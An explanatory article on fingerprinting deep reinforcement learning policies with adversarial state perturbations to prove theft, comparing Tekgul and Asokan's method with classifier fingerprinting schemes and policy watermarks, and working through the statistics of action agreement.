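# Adversarial state fingerprints for detecting stolen deep reinforcement learning policies

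## What a stolen policy is and how a fingerprint state exposes it

Adversarial state fingerprinting is a method for recognising stolen copies of programs that learned to act by deep reinforcement learning. Such a program uses a policy, a neural network that picks an action for each state its agent observes. The policy's owner searches for small changes to its input that make it switch from its usual action. Given the same altered input, a copy switches in the same way, while a policy that someone else trained for the same task mostly keeps its usual action. Close agreement between two policies on altered inputs is therefore evidence that one derives from the other. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) introduced the first scheme of this kind, adapting earlier work on image classifiers.

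Good policies are expensive to train. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes them as a new form of intellectual property. A company that ships a policy inside a product gives other people a copy of it.

### A policy that plays Pong

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. In the usual loop, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent receives a state, its policy chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

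The Atari game Pong, one of the two games in Tekgul and Asokan's experiments, illustrates the terms. The agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so a state usually consists of the last four frames. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) shrink each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so a state is a block of 28,224 numbers. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page lists six actions, all joystick commands, including doing nothing; Tekgul and Asokan cut these to four. The reward is one point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and minus one when it gets past the agent's.

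In Pong, an episode is one complete game, which ends when either side has 21 points, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones during training, but Huang and colleagues add them up without this discount to measure a trained agent. A return of +21 is a perfect game, and every Pong policy that Tekgul and Asokan trained reached it.

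Their agents use three training algorithms, which differ in how the agent chooses an action. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return the agent can expect from each available action if it plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so the same state always produces the same action.

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a network that directly outputs a probability for each action, and the agent uses these probabilities to choose its action. A critic network estimates how much future reward to expect from a state, which provides a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected. PPO differs from A2C mainly in keeping each updated policy close to the previous one.

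### Changing the state by a small amount

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small numbers, one for each number in the state, that changes the policy's action when added to the state. If s is a clean state, as the environment gives it, r is the perturbation and π(s) is the action the policy chooses, then π(s + r) differs from π(s). Someone who has the network's weights can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel lowers the usual action's score, and r is made up of those adjustments.

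To keep r small, researchers usually limit its l-infinity norm, the size of its largest entry. A limit of ε allows every pixel to change by up to ε. Tekgul and Asokan set ε to 0.05. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Attacks can work with far smaller changes. Huang and colleagues found that a limit of 0.001 often cut an Atari agent's return by half or more, and a change of that size disappears when the image is rounded to 8-bit values. In one of their Pong examples, the attack makes a DQN agent miss a ball it was about to return and lose the point. A fingerprint is harder to design than an attack because it has to keep working after a thief has altered the network, and it should not affect other people's policies.

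The same perturbation can mislead a policy on most of the states it encounters. Tekgul and Marchal (2021) computed such perturbations in advance in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Such a perturbation is a universal mask, and adding it to a clean state produces a fingerprint state.

### Owner, thief and verifier

The owner has the original policy, called the source policy, including all its weights. The owner computes the fingerprints, preferably registers them with a date, and hands them over when a dispute arises.

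The thief has obtained the source policy without permission. Tekgul and Asokan consider leaks through hardware or software flaws, such as the extraction of a model from the device it runs on. They do not test theft by imitating a policy's visible play. The thief also has enough computing power and access to a similar environment to retrain the copy a little. This retraining is meant to defeat any ownership test, but the copy must still play well enough to sell. The thief suspects that such a test exists and, in the harder versions of the experiment, knows that it relies on adversarial perturbations, though not which ones.

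Tekgul and Asokan assume that a thief with those resources would still steal because they could not train an equally good policy from scratch. The Pong results do not support this, since policies trained independently of the source also win 21 to 0. The assumption looks more plausible in their other game, MsPacman, where they deliberately chose the best performers as sources. The A2C source averaged 3,316 points, against 2,552 for the best of its five independent policies. The DQN source's lead was smaller, at 2,620 to 2,484, and well within the variation from game to game.

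The verifier is a third party whom both sides trust. In Tekgul and Asokan's conference slides, the verifier can look inside the source policy but has only black-box access to the suspect, which means it can observe the suspect's behaviour but not its weights or training algorithm. The verifier can also add a mask to the states the suspect receives while it plays. Tekgul and Marchal report that adding a ready-made mask takes about 0.027 milliseconds, and a new frame arrives only about every 17 milliseconds, so the game does not have to pause. If there is doubt about whether a fingerprint is specific to the source, the verifier can train independent policies and test the fingerprint on them.

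A verifier can often observe only a suspect policy's behaviour. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) and *LiteGuard* (2026) both describe a thief who resells the model behind an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. According to *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), providers now offer robot policies as hosted services or as sealed packages that run on the customer's site, both of which hide the weights. Even with the suspect's weights, a verifier could not rely on comparing them directly with the original's, because further training changes them.

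Black-box access in Tekgul and Asokan's sense is still fairly permissive. Amir and colleagues consider an auditor who has only video footage of a robot. That auditor could not add a mask, so this kind of fingerprint would be useless.

### The test on five states

The fingerprint test provokes mistakes and checks whether the suspect makes the same ones as the source, much as a teacher who suspects copying compares wrong answers. Matching moves in ordinary play are weaker evidence, because two good Pong players will often make the same move when it is the right one.

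The verifier lets the suspect policy play, adds the mask to its states for a short stretch, and records its actions. The source policy then receives the same altered states. If the two played separate games, a different action would leave the paddle in a different place, and the policies would soon face different states.

Suppose the stretch is five states long and the thief has retrained the copy slightly. The moves below are invented, and for simplicity all three policies choose the same moves on the clean states.

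| State | Source, clean | Source, perturbed | Copy, perturbed | Independent policy, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | down | down | up |
| 2 | stay | down | down | stay |
| 3 | down | down | down | down |
| 4 | up | stay | stay | down |
| 5 | down | up | stay | down |

A policy's fooling rate is the share of states in which the perturbation changes that policy's own action. The source changes its action in states 1, 2, 4 and 5, so its fooling rate is 4/5, or 0.8. The copy's fooling rate is also 0.8. The independent policy changes its action only in state 4, so its rate is 0.2.

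Action agreement is the share of perturbed states on which two policies take the same action, regardless of what either would have done on the clean states. The source and the copy agree in the first four states, so their agreement is 0.8. The source and the independent policy agree only in state 3, so their agreement is 0.2. Two policies choosing at random among four actions would agree about a quarter of the time. Tekgul and Asokan count a mask as evidence of theft once agreement reaches 0.5.

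Rows 1, 2 and 4 are evidence of theft. In each, the mask changes the source's clean action, and the copy switches to the same replacement. The independent policy never matches the source in this way. In state 4 the mask changes its action too, but to a different one, which counts as disagreement. In state 5 the mask still changes the copy's action, but because of the thief's retraining, the new action no longer matches the source's.

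In State 3, the mask didn't change any of the three policies' actions, but the row still raises every policy's agreement with the source. If every row were like this, the independent policy would score 1.0 and look stolen. High agreement is therefore evidence of theft only if the mask has a high fooling rate on the source, and Tekgul and Asokan reject any candidate mask with a rate below 0.8.

A policy in effect divides all possible states into regions, one for each action, and a perturbation pushes a state across a border. Yang and colleagues build on the observation, from image classifiers, that these borders differ between networks even when both learned from the same data. An independent policy therefore has its own borders, while a copy makes the same mistakes as its source because it inherits the source's borders and light retraining moves them only a little.

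This is only a tendency. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one Atari policy also harmed policies trained separately for the same game, although usually less. An owner who chose a perturbation only because it fooled the source policy could accuse innocent people, so Tekgul and Asokan's search also penalises masks that mislead independent policies.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

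The fingerprint states expose a weakness that the finished policy already has, whereas a watermark is something the owner adds, usually during training, to detect later. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes watermarking as invasive and fingerprinting as non-invasive. Neither method prevents theft, but both help to prove it afterwards and deter thieves who expect to be caught.

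Watermarks for policies came before fingerprints. In 2019, Behzadan and Hsu trained a policy to respond in a recognisable way to a sequence of states from outside its normal environment. Chen and colleagues (2021) instead took their sequence from the normal environment, choosing states where an unusual action does no damage. Tekgul and Asokan point out that Behzadan and Hsu's method needs a separate environment for the check, while Chen and colleagues' method requires changes to both the training process and the reward. A fingerprint requires no separate environment and no changes to training or reward, so the owner can compute one for a policy that has been on the market for years.

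Newer watermarks have made the distinction between watermarks and fingerprints less clear. The one from Liu and colleagues requires no retraining. It replaces the random numbers from which a robot policy generates its movements with numbers that depend on a secret key, and the verifier later works back from the movements to the key. Liu and colleagues call this mark a fingerprint, but the owner still has to add it, and it disappears if the thief runs the policy with an ordinary source of random numbers. It also works only on policies that use random numbers, which excludes a DQN agent that always plays its highest-valued action.

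Watermarks have a clear advantage in tracing leaks, because an owner can give each customer a different key and find out which of them leaked the policy. Fingerprints can't identify the leaker if every customer received the same policy, since all the copies share the same fingerprints. The literature is divided on which approach better survives tampering. Jiang and colleagues say watermarks verify ownership more accurately and fingerprints are limited against varied and adaptive attacks, while Tekgul and Asokan, citing work on classifiers, consider fingerprints more robust.

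### What a fingerprint has to achieve

Two of the three requirements Tekgul and Asokan set for a scheme are effectiveness, which means that it identifies stolen policies, and integrity, which means that it does not accuse policies that other people trained independently. Lowering the threshold for agreement flags more altered copies but also more independent policies. Both requirements apply to the final verdict, which their scheme reaches by a vote among several masks, so a single mask that happens to mislead an independent policy need not lead to a false accusation.

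The method works by causing mistakes, so it does not require the suspect agent to play well during the test. It keeps the perturbed stretch short because an agent whose play suddenly collapses might alert the thief, and a game that ends early may leave too few states to compare.

The remaining requirement is robustness, which means that the scheme withstands a thief who tries to remove the evidence. The thief might fine-tune the copy by training it further, or prune it by deleting its weakest connections. The agent might also try to detect perturbed states and act differently on them. A scheme is robust if it still identifies the copy, or if the changes that prevent identification also substantially damage the policy's play. The second condition is reasonable because a badly damaged policy has little value to a thief. However, it allows a missed copy to count as a success, and someone has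 to decide how much lost return counts as substantial damage.

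## How fingerprint inputs are found for image classifiers

Researchers searched for fingerprint inputs for image classifiers before they did so for policies. An image classifier gives an image one label from a fixed list, much as a policy picks one action for a state. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and outputs the label with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of images for which two labels tie for the highest logit. The classifier's owner looks for fingerprint images near this boundary.

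How hard a stolen model is to detect depends heavily on how the thief obtained it. A fine-tuned or pruned copy starts from the source model's weights. To make an imitated copy, the thief trains a model from scratch on the source model's answers to a large set of images. Most progress since 2019 has been on imitated copies, but they are still the hardest to detect.

### Points just across the boundary

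Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, proposed the scheme that most later authors use for comparison. The owner takes a training image that the source model labels i, chooses another label j, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

ReLU(Z_i − Z_j + k) + ReLU(max Z_t − Z_i)

Here Z_i and Z_j are the logits of the two labels, t runs over the other labels, and ReLU(s) is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. The left-hand term is zero when Z_j exceeds Z_i by at least k. The right-hand term is zero when no other label has a higher logit than i. When both are zero, the image lies just across the border between i and j, and k controls how far across.

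The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, usually for only a few steps. Cao and colleagues got the best results when j was the label that the source model considered least likely for the starting image. They repeated the search to produce 100 images, which form the fingerprint together with the source model's labels for them. The verifier sends the images to the suspect and calculates the matching rate, the share that the suspect labels the same way as the source model. This rate is the classifier's equivalent of action agreement. The test assumes that the owner is honest and has not fabricated the images.

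IPGuard is fast because it doesn't minimize the change to each image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it produced 100 images in 38 seconds. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, took five and a half hours and separated copies from independent models about as well.

The altered copies had much higher matching rates than the independent models. On CIFAR-10, all 15 copies scored at least 0.71, and none of the 80 independent models scored above 0.09. The lowest-scoring copy had lost seven sixteenths of the filters in its prunable layers, and its accuracy had dropped from 91% to 88%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, every copy scored at least 0.90 and every independent model at most 0.01.

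These figures are probably too optimistic, because Cao and colleagues report them for the value of k that worked best on the same suspects, while an owner has to choose k before testing a suspect model. When Yang and colleagues reran IPGuard on CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen fine-tuned copy had a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent model only 74% of the time. This probability is called the AUC, and most later papers report it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance performance.

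### Inputs that fool copies and spare independent models

Cao and colleagues did not test imitated copies, and IPGuard detects them poorly. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) found that imitated copies gave the expected label on 17.6% of IPGuard's images, while independent models did so on 16.3%. The AUC was 0.63.

IPGuard's search uses only the source model, so nothing in it favours images that fool copies over images that fool everyone, or images that fool only the source. Lukas and colleagues put both groups into the search. They call an adversarial image conferrable if it carries over to models derived from the source but not to independent ones, and they score it as

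Confer(S, R, x; t) = Transfer(S, x; t) × (1 − Transfer(R, x; t))

S is a group of imitated copies, R is a group of independent models, and Transfer is the share of a group that gives image x the label t. If nine out of ten imitated copies and two out of ten independent models give that label, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If all twenty models give it, the score is 0, because the image doesn't distinguish imitated copies from independent models.

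To search for such images, the owner trains 18 imitated copies on the source model's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels. A share of models changes in jumps, which gradient descent can't follow, so the search uses each group's average output instead. It multiplies the copies' average for each label by one minus the independent models' average, and converts the results into probabilities. Call this combined model E. The search then minimises

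L = α·H(1, max E(x′)) − β·H(M(x), M(x′)) + γ·H(M(x′), S(x′))

M is the source model, x the original image, x′ the perturbed one and S(x′) the imitated copies' average output. H is cross-entropy, which grows as two sets of probabilities move apart. The α term pushes E towards high confidence in some label. The β term has a minus sign, so it rewards images that change the source model's answer from its original one. The γ term keeps the imitated copies' average output close to the source model's new answer. Lukas and colleagues give all three terms a weight of 1, change each pixel by at most ε, and keep only images that score at least 0.95 on the 36 models.

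The scores were much lower on models outside the search. With ε at 0.01, the average was 0.49. Imitated copies gave the expected label 85% of the time, but independent models also gave it 42% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Lukas and colleagues think similar classes explain part of this. The search often changes the label of a cat image to "dog", and an independent model that misclassifies the cat is likely to label it "dog" too. They also suggest that training more models for the search would help.

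Detection can still work, because the verifier needs only a gap between the match rates of copies and independent models. With ε at 0.025, well-trained imitated copies matched about 30 percentage points more often than independent models, and the threshold was 75%. In a small test on ten unseen models, the AUC was 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard.

A thief can defeat the method with adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data so that small perturbations no longer change the model's answer. When Lukas and colleagues trained an imitated copy this way from scratch, its matching rate fell to 15%, far below the threshold and below the rate of independently trained models. The copy was still slightly more accurate than the source model, at 89.75% against 89.30%. Starting from a network pretrained on other images also removed the fingerprint, provided the thief had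 images from the source model's dataset.

### Comparing responses to one perturbation

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, suggest why IPGuard has trouble with imitated copies. When they gave imitated copies images on which the source model's top two labels tied exactly, the copies usually scored one label far above the other. Imitation reproduces the decision boundary's general layout but shifts it locally, so a fingerprint that depends on one precise point is easily lost.

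Their remedy is a universal perturbation, the image version of a universal mask. Because it works in many places at once, it reflects the overall shape of the boundary. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner computes a universal perturbation v that changes the source model's label on more than 80% of images.
2. The owner sorts the training images into 100 clusters, according to how the source model's last layer represents them, and takes one image from each. This spreads the test over many parts of the boundary.
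3. The verifier gives the suspect each image with and without v and joins all the outputs into one long list.
4. An encoder, a separate neural network, compresses this list into a short vector. The verifier compares it with the source model's vector by the angle between them, which gives a similarity close to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

The owner trains the encoder beforehand, using contrastive learning on five imitated copies and five independent models. The training pulls the vectors of the source model and its imitated copies together and pushes those of the independent models away. The encoder doesn't use a list of expected labels. It learns which features of the response distinguish the two groups, including changes in confidence that leave the label unchanged.

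On CIFAR-10, imitated copies had an average similarity of about 0.99 to the source model, and independent models between 0.05 and 0.30. The method's AUC was 1.0, compared with 0.75 for IPGuard. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset on which the imitated copies were also less accurate, the AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for IPGuard. Peng and colleagues then replaced the universal perturbation with one computed separately for each image and kept the rest of the method the same. This made imitated copies and independent models harder to tell apart, so the encoder alone does not explain the method's performance.

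The encoder works best when it receives the suspect's confidence in several labels. The gap between the groups narrowed but did not disappear when the suspect returned only its highest confidence value. A verifier who can observe only a policy's actions would have even less information.

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned, pruned and compressed the imitated copies, and all kept similarities above 0.88. Adversarial training hid the copies after 270 rounds, but by then their performance had dropped by 0.17. Peng and colleagues conclude that a thief has to choose between a good model and an undetected one. The experiment by Lukas and colleagues makes that doubtful, since their thief avoided detection without such a loss in performance. Peng and colleagues also used a simple dataset of clothing pictures and applied adversarial training to finished copies, whereas a determined thief could include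 it from the beginning.

### How far from the boundary

Anyone who makes fingerprints by perturbing images has to choose how far to push them across the decision boundary. Even slight fine-tuning can move the boundary past an image that lies right on it, so that the copy returns to the old label. An image pushed far across may resemble the new class so strongly that any competent model, copied or not, gives it the new label.

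The experiments show both effects. As Cao and colleagues raised k from zero on the CIFAR datasets, the separation between copies and independent models at first improved, because altered copies matched more reliably, then worsened as independent models also matched more often. When they tried a cruder attack that takes one large step across the boundary, some independent models on CIFAR-10 matched on 78% of the images and some real copies on only 74%, so no threshold could have separated all the copies from all the independent models. When Lukas and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.15, the matching rate of imitated copies rose from 85% to 98%, but that of independent models rose from 42% to 75%, and the conferrability score fell from 0.49 to 0.24. Tekgul and Asokan later tested minimum-distance masks on policies.

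Earlier authors found a suitable distance by trial and error. Yang and colleagues derive a range for it. They start with an image that the source model labels very confidently and use the Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. They then multiply this perturbation by a stretch factor τ. At τ = 1 the image is on the boundary, and larger values carry it further across. The factor should satisfy

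1 + 2e/(c·d) < τ < m/(2·L·d)

where

- d is the length of the smallest perturbation
- e is the most that a thief's alterations change any logit
- c is how steeply the new label's lead grows at the boundary of the source model
- m is the smallest lead that any independent model gives the original label on the unperturbed image
- L is the fastest rate at which an independent model's logits change as the image changes.

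The lower limit protects against alteration. In the worst case, the thief's changes lower the new label's logit by e and raise the old label's by e, so the new label must lead by more than 2e to stay on top. The image lies (τ − 1)·d beyond the boundary, where the new label leads by roughly c·(τ − 1)·d. Requiring this lead to exceed 2e gives the lower limit.

The upper limit ensures that independent models keep their original answer. Such a model starts with a logit lead of at least m for the original label. Over a distance of τ·d, each logit can change by at most L·τ·d, so the lead can shrink by at most 2·L·τ·d. The answer stays the same as long as this is less than m.

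With invented values of d = 0.5, e = 0.5, c = 4, m = 6 and L = 2, τ must lie between 1.5 and 3, and 2.25 is equally far from both limits. In practice e depends on where the image ends up and therefore on τ. Yang and colleagues try a grid of values, discard those that break either limit and keep the one farthest from the limits. If no value works, they discard the image.

Nobody can measure e, m and L over every possible copy and independent model, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from six of each. Estimates close to the worst case left no usable images. Using the median values of m and L yielded 56 fingerprints and an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10. Relaxing the limits much further produced 1,158 fingerprints, but the AUC fell to 0.896.

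The relaxation weakens the theory considerably. When m is the median, half of the sampled independent models have a smaller lead than the formula assumes, and the lower limit already relied on treating the boundary region as a straight slope. The formula is still a sensible way to choose a distance for each image, but it does not guarantee that a particular fingerprint will work. Choosing the distance this way does seem to help, since versions of the method that set τ to one of the two limits did worse.

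Yang and colleagues tested the method on 120 copies, some of them imitated, and 120 independent models. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.957, compared with 0.850 for the method of Peng and colleagues and 0.715 for IPGuard. The AUC was 0.979 on fine-tuned copies and 0.983 on adversarially trained copies, both of which started from the source model's weights. On imitated copies it was only 0.756. At the threshold they report for imitated copies, the test identified 80% of them and wrongly flagged 22% of the independent models. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the AUC for imitated copies was 0.596, little better than chance.

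### Whether the inputs need to be adversarial

*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested whether ordinary images work as well as specially made ones. It used 1,081 ImageNet classifiers, made up of 35 public models and 1,046 altered versions of them. The alterations included fine-tuning, pruning, compressing the input images, and randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image and combines the model's predictions for the noisy versions. The study only included altered versions that lost no more than 15% of the original's accuracy.

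The verifier sends the suspect ordinary photographs and notes which ones it labels correctly. The method then measures how much the source model's record of right and wrong answers reveals about the suspect's record. Maho and colleagues define the distance between the two models as

D = 1 − I / min(H_source, H_suspect)

I is the mutual information between the two records, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each H is the entropy of one record, or how unpredictable it is. The distance is 0 if the records are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Two good classifiers both get easy photographs right, so the useful evidence comes from the hard ones.

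Maho and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the comparisons between unrelated models led to a false accusation. With 100 randomly chosen photographs, their method detected 79.4% of the altered models, while IPGuard detected 66.9% with 100 of its own images and only 72.7% with 200. Choosing 70% of the photographs from those that the source model gets wrong raised their method's detection rate to 91.1%, and choosing the photographs on which known models disagreed most raised it to 95.2%. IPGuard did especially badly against randomised smoothing because smoothing distorts the boundary that its fingerprint depends on.

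Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) used an even simpler baseline in *Queries, Representation & Detection*. The owner collects ordinary images that the source model misclassifies, and the verifier checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers, as an unaltered copy always does.

They also prove a limit on false accusations. Suppose the source model has accuracy a, an independent suspect has accuracy b, and the two disagree on a share δ of all images. On an image that the source model gets wrong, the suspect gives a different answer with probability at least (δ − (1 − b))/(1 − a). If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of images, that probability is at least 0.5, compared with 0.15 on a random image. Taking a majority vote over many images makes errors rarer.

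Godinot and colleagues ran the baseline and several published schemes on two existing collections of stolen and independent models. The table shows the share of stolen models detected with 100 queries at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Stolen model | IPGuard | Random images | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned copy | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
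| Imitated from output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Imitated from labels | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Imitated from labels, adversarial variant | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Even random images identify every fine-tuned copy in these collections, so a perfect score on those copies is weak evidence that a scheme is good. Godinot and colleagues conclude that the field's tests have been too easy. Schemes differ on the imitated copies, where the misclassified images outperform IPGuard in every comparison.

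Defenders of adversarial inputs can reply that the comparisons left out their strongest methods. Maho and colleagues compared their detection of altered models only with IPGuard's, and Godinot and colleagues reran IPGuard and one other adversarial scheme. Neither group reran conferrable examples or the universal perturbations of Peng and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues compared the misclassified-image baseline with newer methods. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was 0.723, about the same as IPGuard's but well below 0.850 for Peng and colleagues' method and 0.957 for their own. After adversarial training the gap widened, with the baseline at 0.627 and their method at 0.983. Yang and colleagues were testing their own method, but not every result favoured it. On CIFAR-100 copies that had been through both pruning and imitation, the baseline scored slightly higher, at 0.601 to 0.574. The baseline also took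 20 seconds to prepare, while their method took 33 minutes.

Maho and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary images are less useful when a classifier is nearly perfect, because it makes too few mistakes to compare. An adversarial search can create mistakes where none occur naturally. The two approaches also work well together. When Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's search from images that the source model already misclassified, detection rose by 10 percentage points.

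These results are all for classifiers and don't carry over directly to policies, because a game state seldom has a correct answer to count mistakes against, and each action affects which states come next.

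## Why one state proves little about a policy

The classifier schemes send the suspect model a list of separate images. The equivalent for a policy would be a list of separate fingerprint states, each with the action the source policy takes in it. Tekgul and Asokan rejected this design, arguing that a game state has no single correct action and that showing an agent a chosen state requires a special test environment. *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) adds that many policies choose their actions partly at random, and that one abnormal action can affect everything that follows.

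### States without a correct action

In a game, several actions are often equally good. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of an agent that can't steer while falling and of two routes to the same place (up then left, or left then up). Two policies can differ in many such states and still have exactly the same value.

Schaul and colleagues also measured how often a policy's preferred action changes during training by comparing DQN-type networks before and after a single update on 15 Atari games. In one type of agent, the update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. Late in training on Pong, each update still changed it in about 5% of states, although the agent's performance had stopped changing. Practitioners generally expected slower change. When Schaul's team asked more than 50 of them how many updates it takes to change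 the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

A thief's retraining could therefore change a copy's action in any particular state without making the copy play worse. The effect on a real copy is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Tekgul and Asokan's thief cuts the learning rate by a factor of 100 to protect the copy's performance, and Schaul and colleagues measured unaltered states, not states altered to change the policy's action.

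*Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (Nelson, 2021) gives more evidence that most actions matter little. A game's branching factor is the average number of new states the player can reach from the current one. Pong has six actions but a branching factor of 1.06 per frame, and Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions but a branching factor of 1.03. The factors are low because the games ignore some inputs and different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. These figures describe only the opening of a game, because Nelson stopped counting at a million distinct states. At 1.06 per frame, Pong reaches that limit after roughly 190 frames, or about three seconds. Even so, the figures suggest that two good policies don't need to agree in most frames.

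### How much one match is worth

Two unrelated policies that choose evenly among four actions agree by chance on 25% of states. An unaltered copy that always takes its preferred action will agree with the source on every state. A match is therefore four times as likely from an unaltered copy as from an unrelated policy, and the ratio is lower if the thief has altered the copy. A verifier who starts out thinking theft is 10% likely should raise that estimate to only about 31% after one match.

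The probabilities of matching on independent states multiply, so unrelated policies agree on five states in a row with probability 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. After five such matches, the same verifier would be 99% sure.

Real policies rarely use all their actions equally. If two policies favor the same action, each choosing it 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, they agree by chance on 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of states. Eleven states must then all match before the probability of a coincidence falls below 0.1%.

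Well-chosen fingerprint states can do better than chance because independent policies usually disagree with the source on them. The table includes an invented case in which an independent policy agrees with the source on only one such state in eight.

| Unrelated policies | Agreement on one state | Most that a match can favour "copy" | Matches needed to get below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, equally likely | 25% | 4 to 1 | 5 |
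| One action at 70%, three at 10% | 52% | 1.9 to 1 | 11 |
| Fingerprint states that mostly spare them | 12.5% | 8 to 1 | 4 |

An owner has to measure the rate on real independent policies and can't assume the one in the last row. Lukas and colleagues chose images that were meant not to mislead independent classifiers, but the images often misled them anyway.

Requiring every state to match also lets altered copies escape detection. If a retrained copy still matches the source on 80% of states, a five-state test detects it only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, and an eleven-state test only 9% of the time. It is better to test more states and require only some of them to match. A test that uses 20 states and requires at least 12 matches detects the same copy 99% of the time, and flags an unrelated policy with 25% agreement less than 0.1% of the time.

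This arithmetic only works if the states are independent, and neighbouring game states are not. Each Pong state consists of four frames, and consecutive states share three of them. Tekgul and Asokan compared two separately trained A2C policies on Pong, applying each of ten masks to 40 states. Agreement averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.47 between masks. If every state had been an independent test, the standard deviation would have been about 0.08. The wider spread means that the policies agreed on nearly all 40 states under some masks and on almost none under others. Forty neighbouring states under one mask can therefore provide little more evidence than a single state, which is why Tekgul and Asokan take a vote among several masks.

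### Policies that choose at random

A policy that draws its actions at random can disagree with an exact copy of itself. Suppose the source chooses among four actions in some state with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. An identical copy makes its own draw, so the two agree only 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42% of the time. A policy that chose evenly among the four would agree with the source 25% of the time. One match therefore favours "copy" by only 1.7 to 1, and one mismatch is almost no evidence against it.

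Counting matches over many states still works, but a verifier would need far more states, roughly 160 independent ones of this kind, to catch 95% of identical copies while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the policies that choose evenly among actions.

The problem disappears if the verifier can compare each policy's most probable action. Tekgul and Asokan seem to have done this, since their identical A2C and PPO policies agreed almost perfectly. If a finished product samples its actions, the verifier may not be able to see which is most probable, and would have to put the agent in the same state repeatedly and estimate the probabilities from its choices.

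### Showing an agent a chosen state

How hard it is to insert a chosen state depends on the verifier's access. If the thief sells the policy through an interface that accepts any observation and returns an action, this objection doesn't apply, because the verifier can submit fingerprint states one at a time, as with images.

It is much stronger for an agent that is already playing, because the game supplies the next state and the verifier has to replace it with an unrelated one. A verifier that can change only the screen must replace four frames in a row to insert one complete Pong state, and the agent also receives mixtures of real and inserted frames before and after. A mask avoids this because the game continues underneath it.

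The objection that one odd action changes all later states applies mainly to tests that use a series of states planned in advance. If a test needs the agent to pass through ten particular states in order, one unexpected action can keep the agent from reaching the rest. A test on a single state doesn't have this problem, and Tekgul and Asokan avoid it by giving the source policy whatever states the suspect reaches.

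An odd action can also hurt the agent. Chen and colleagues worry about crashes in safety-critical tasks such as driving, where one bad moment could be enough. In the two Atari games, the damage was limited even when the mask stayed on for 40 states. Tekgul and Asokan measured it as impact, the loss of return on a scale from 0 for no loss to 1 for the worst possible play. It was between 0.01 and 0.02 in Pong and between 0.18 and 0.28 in MsPacman. (The main text of their paper attaches the averages to the wrong games, but the appendix has them the right way round.)

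### A watermark in an environment of its own

Two groups had already addressed the weakness of single states by using sequences, though for watermarks rather than fingerprints. Behzadan and Hsu, in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a DQN policy on CartPole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A CartPole state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. In the normal environment, the position stays within 4.8 units of the centre and the angle within 24 degrees of vertical.

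Behzadan and Hsu built a second environment from four states outside these limits, with the cart at −5 or 5 and the pole at −25 or 25 degrees. In each state, one push earns a point and leads to the next state, while the other loses a point and ends the episode. The correct pushes are right, left, right, left, after which the loop starts again. During training, the agent spent one episode in this environment for every ten in the normal one.

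The watermarked policy scored the maximum of 500 in both normal CartPole and the watermark environment, so the mark did not harm its normal play. Three unmarked policies, trained with DQN, A2C and PPO, also scored 500 on normal CartPole but averaged only 1.4 to 2.8 in the watermark environment.

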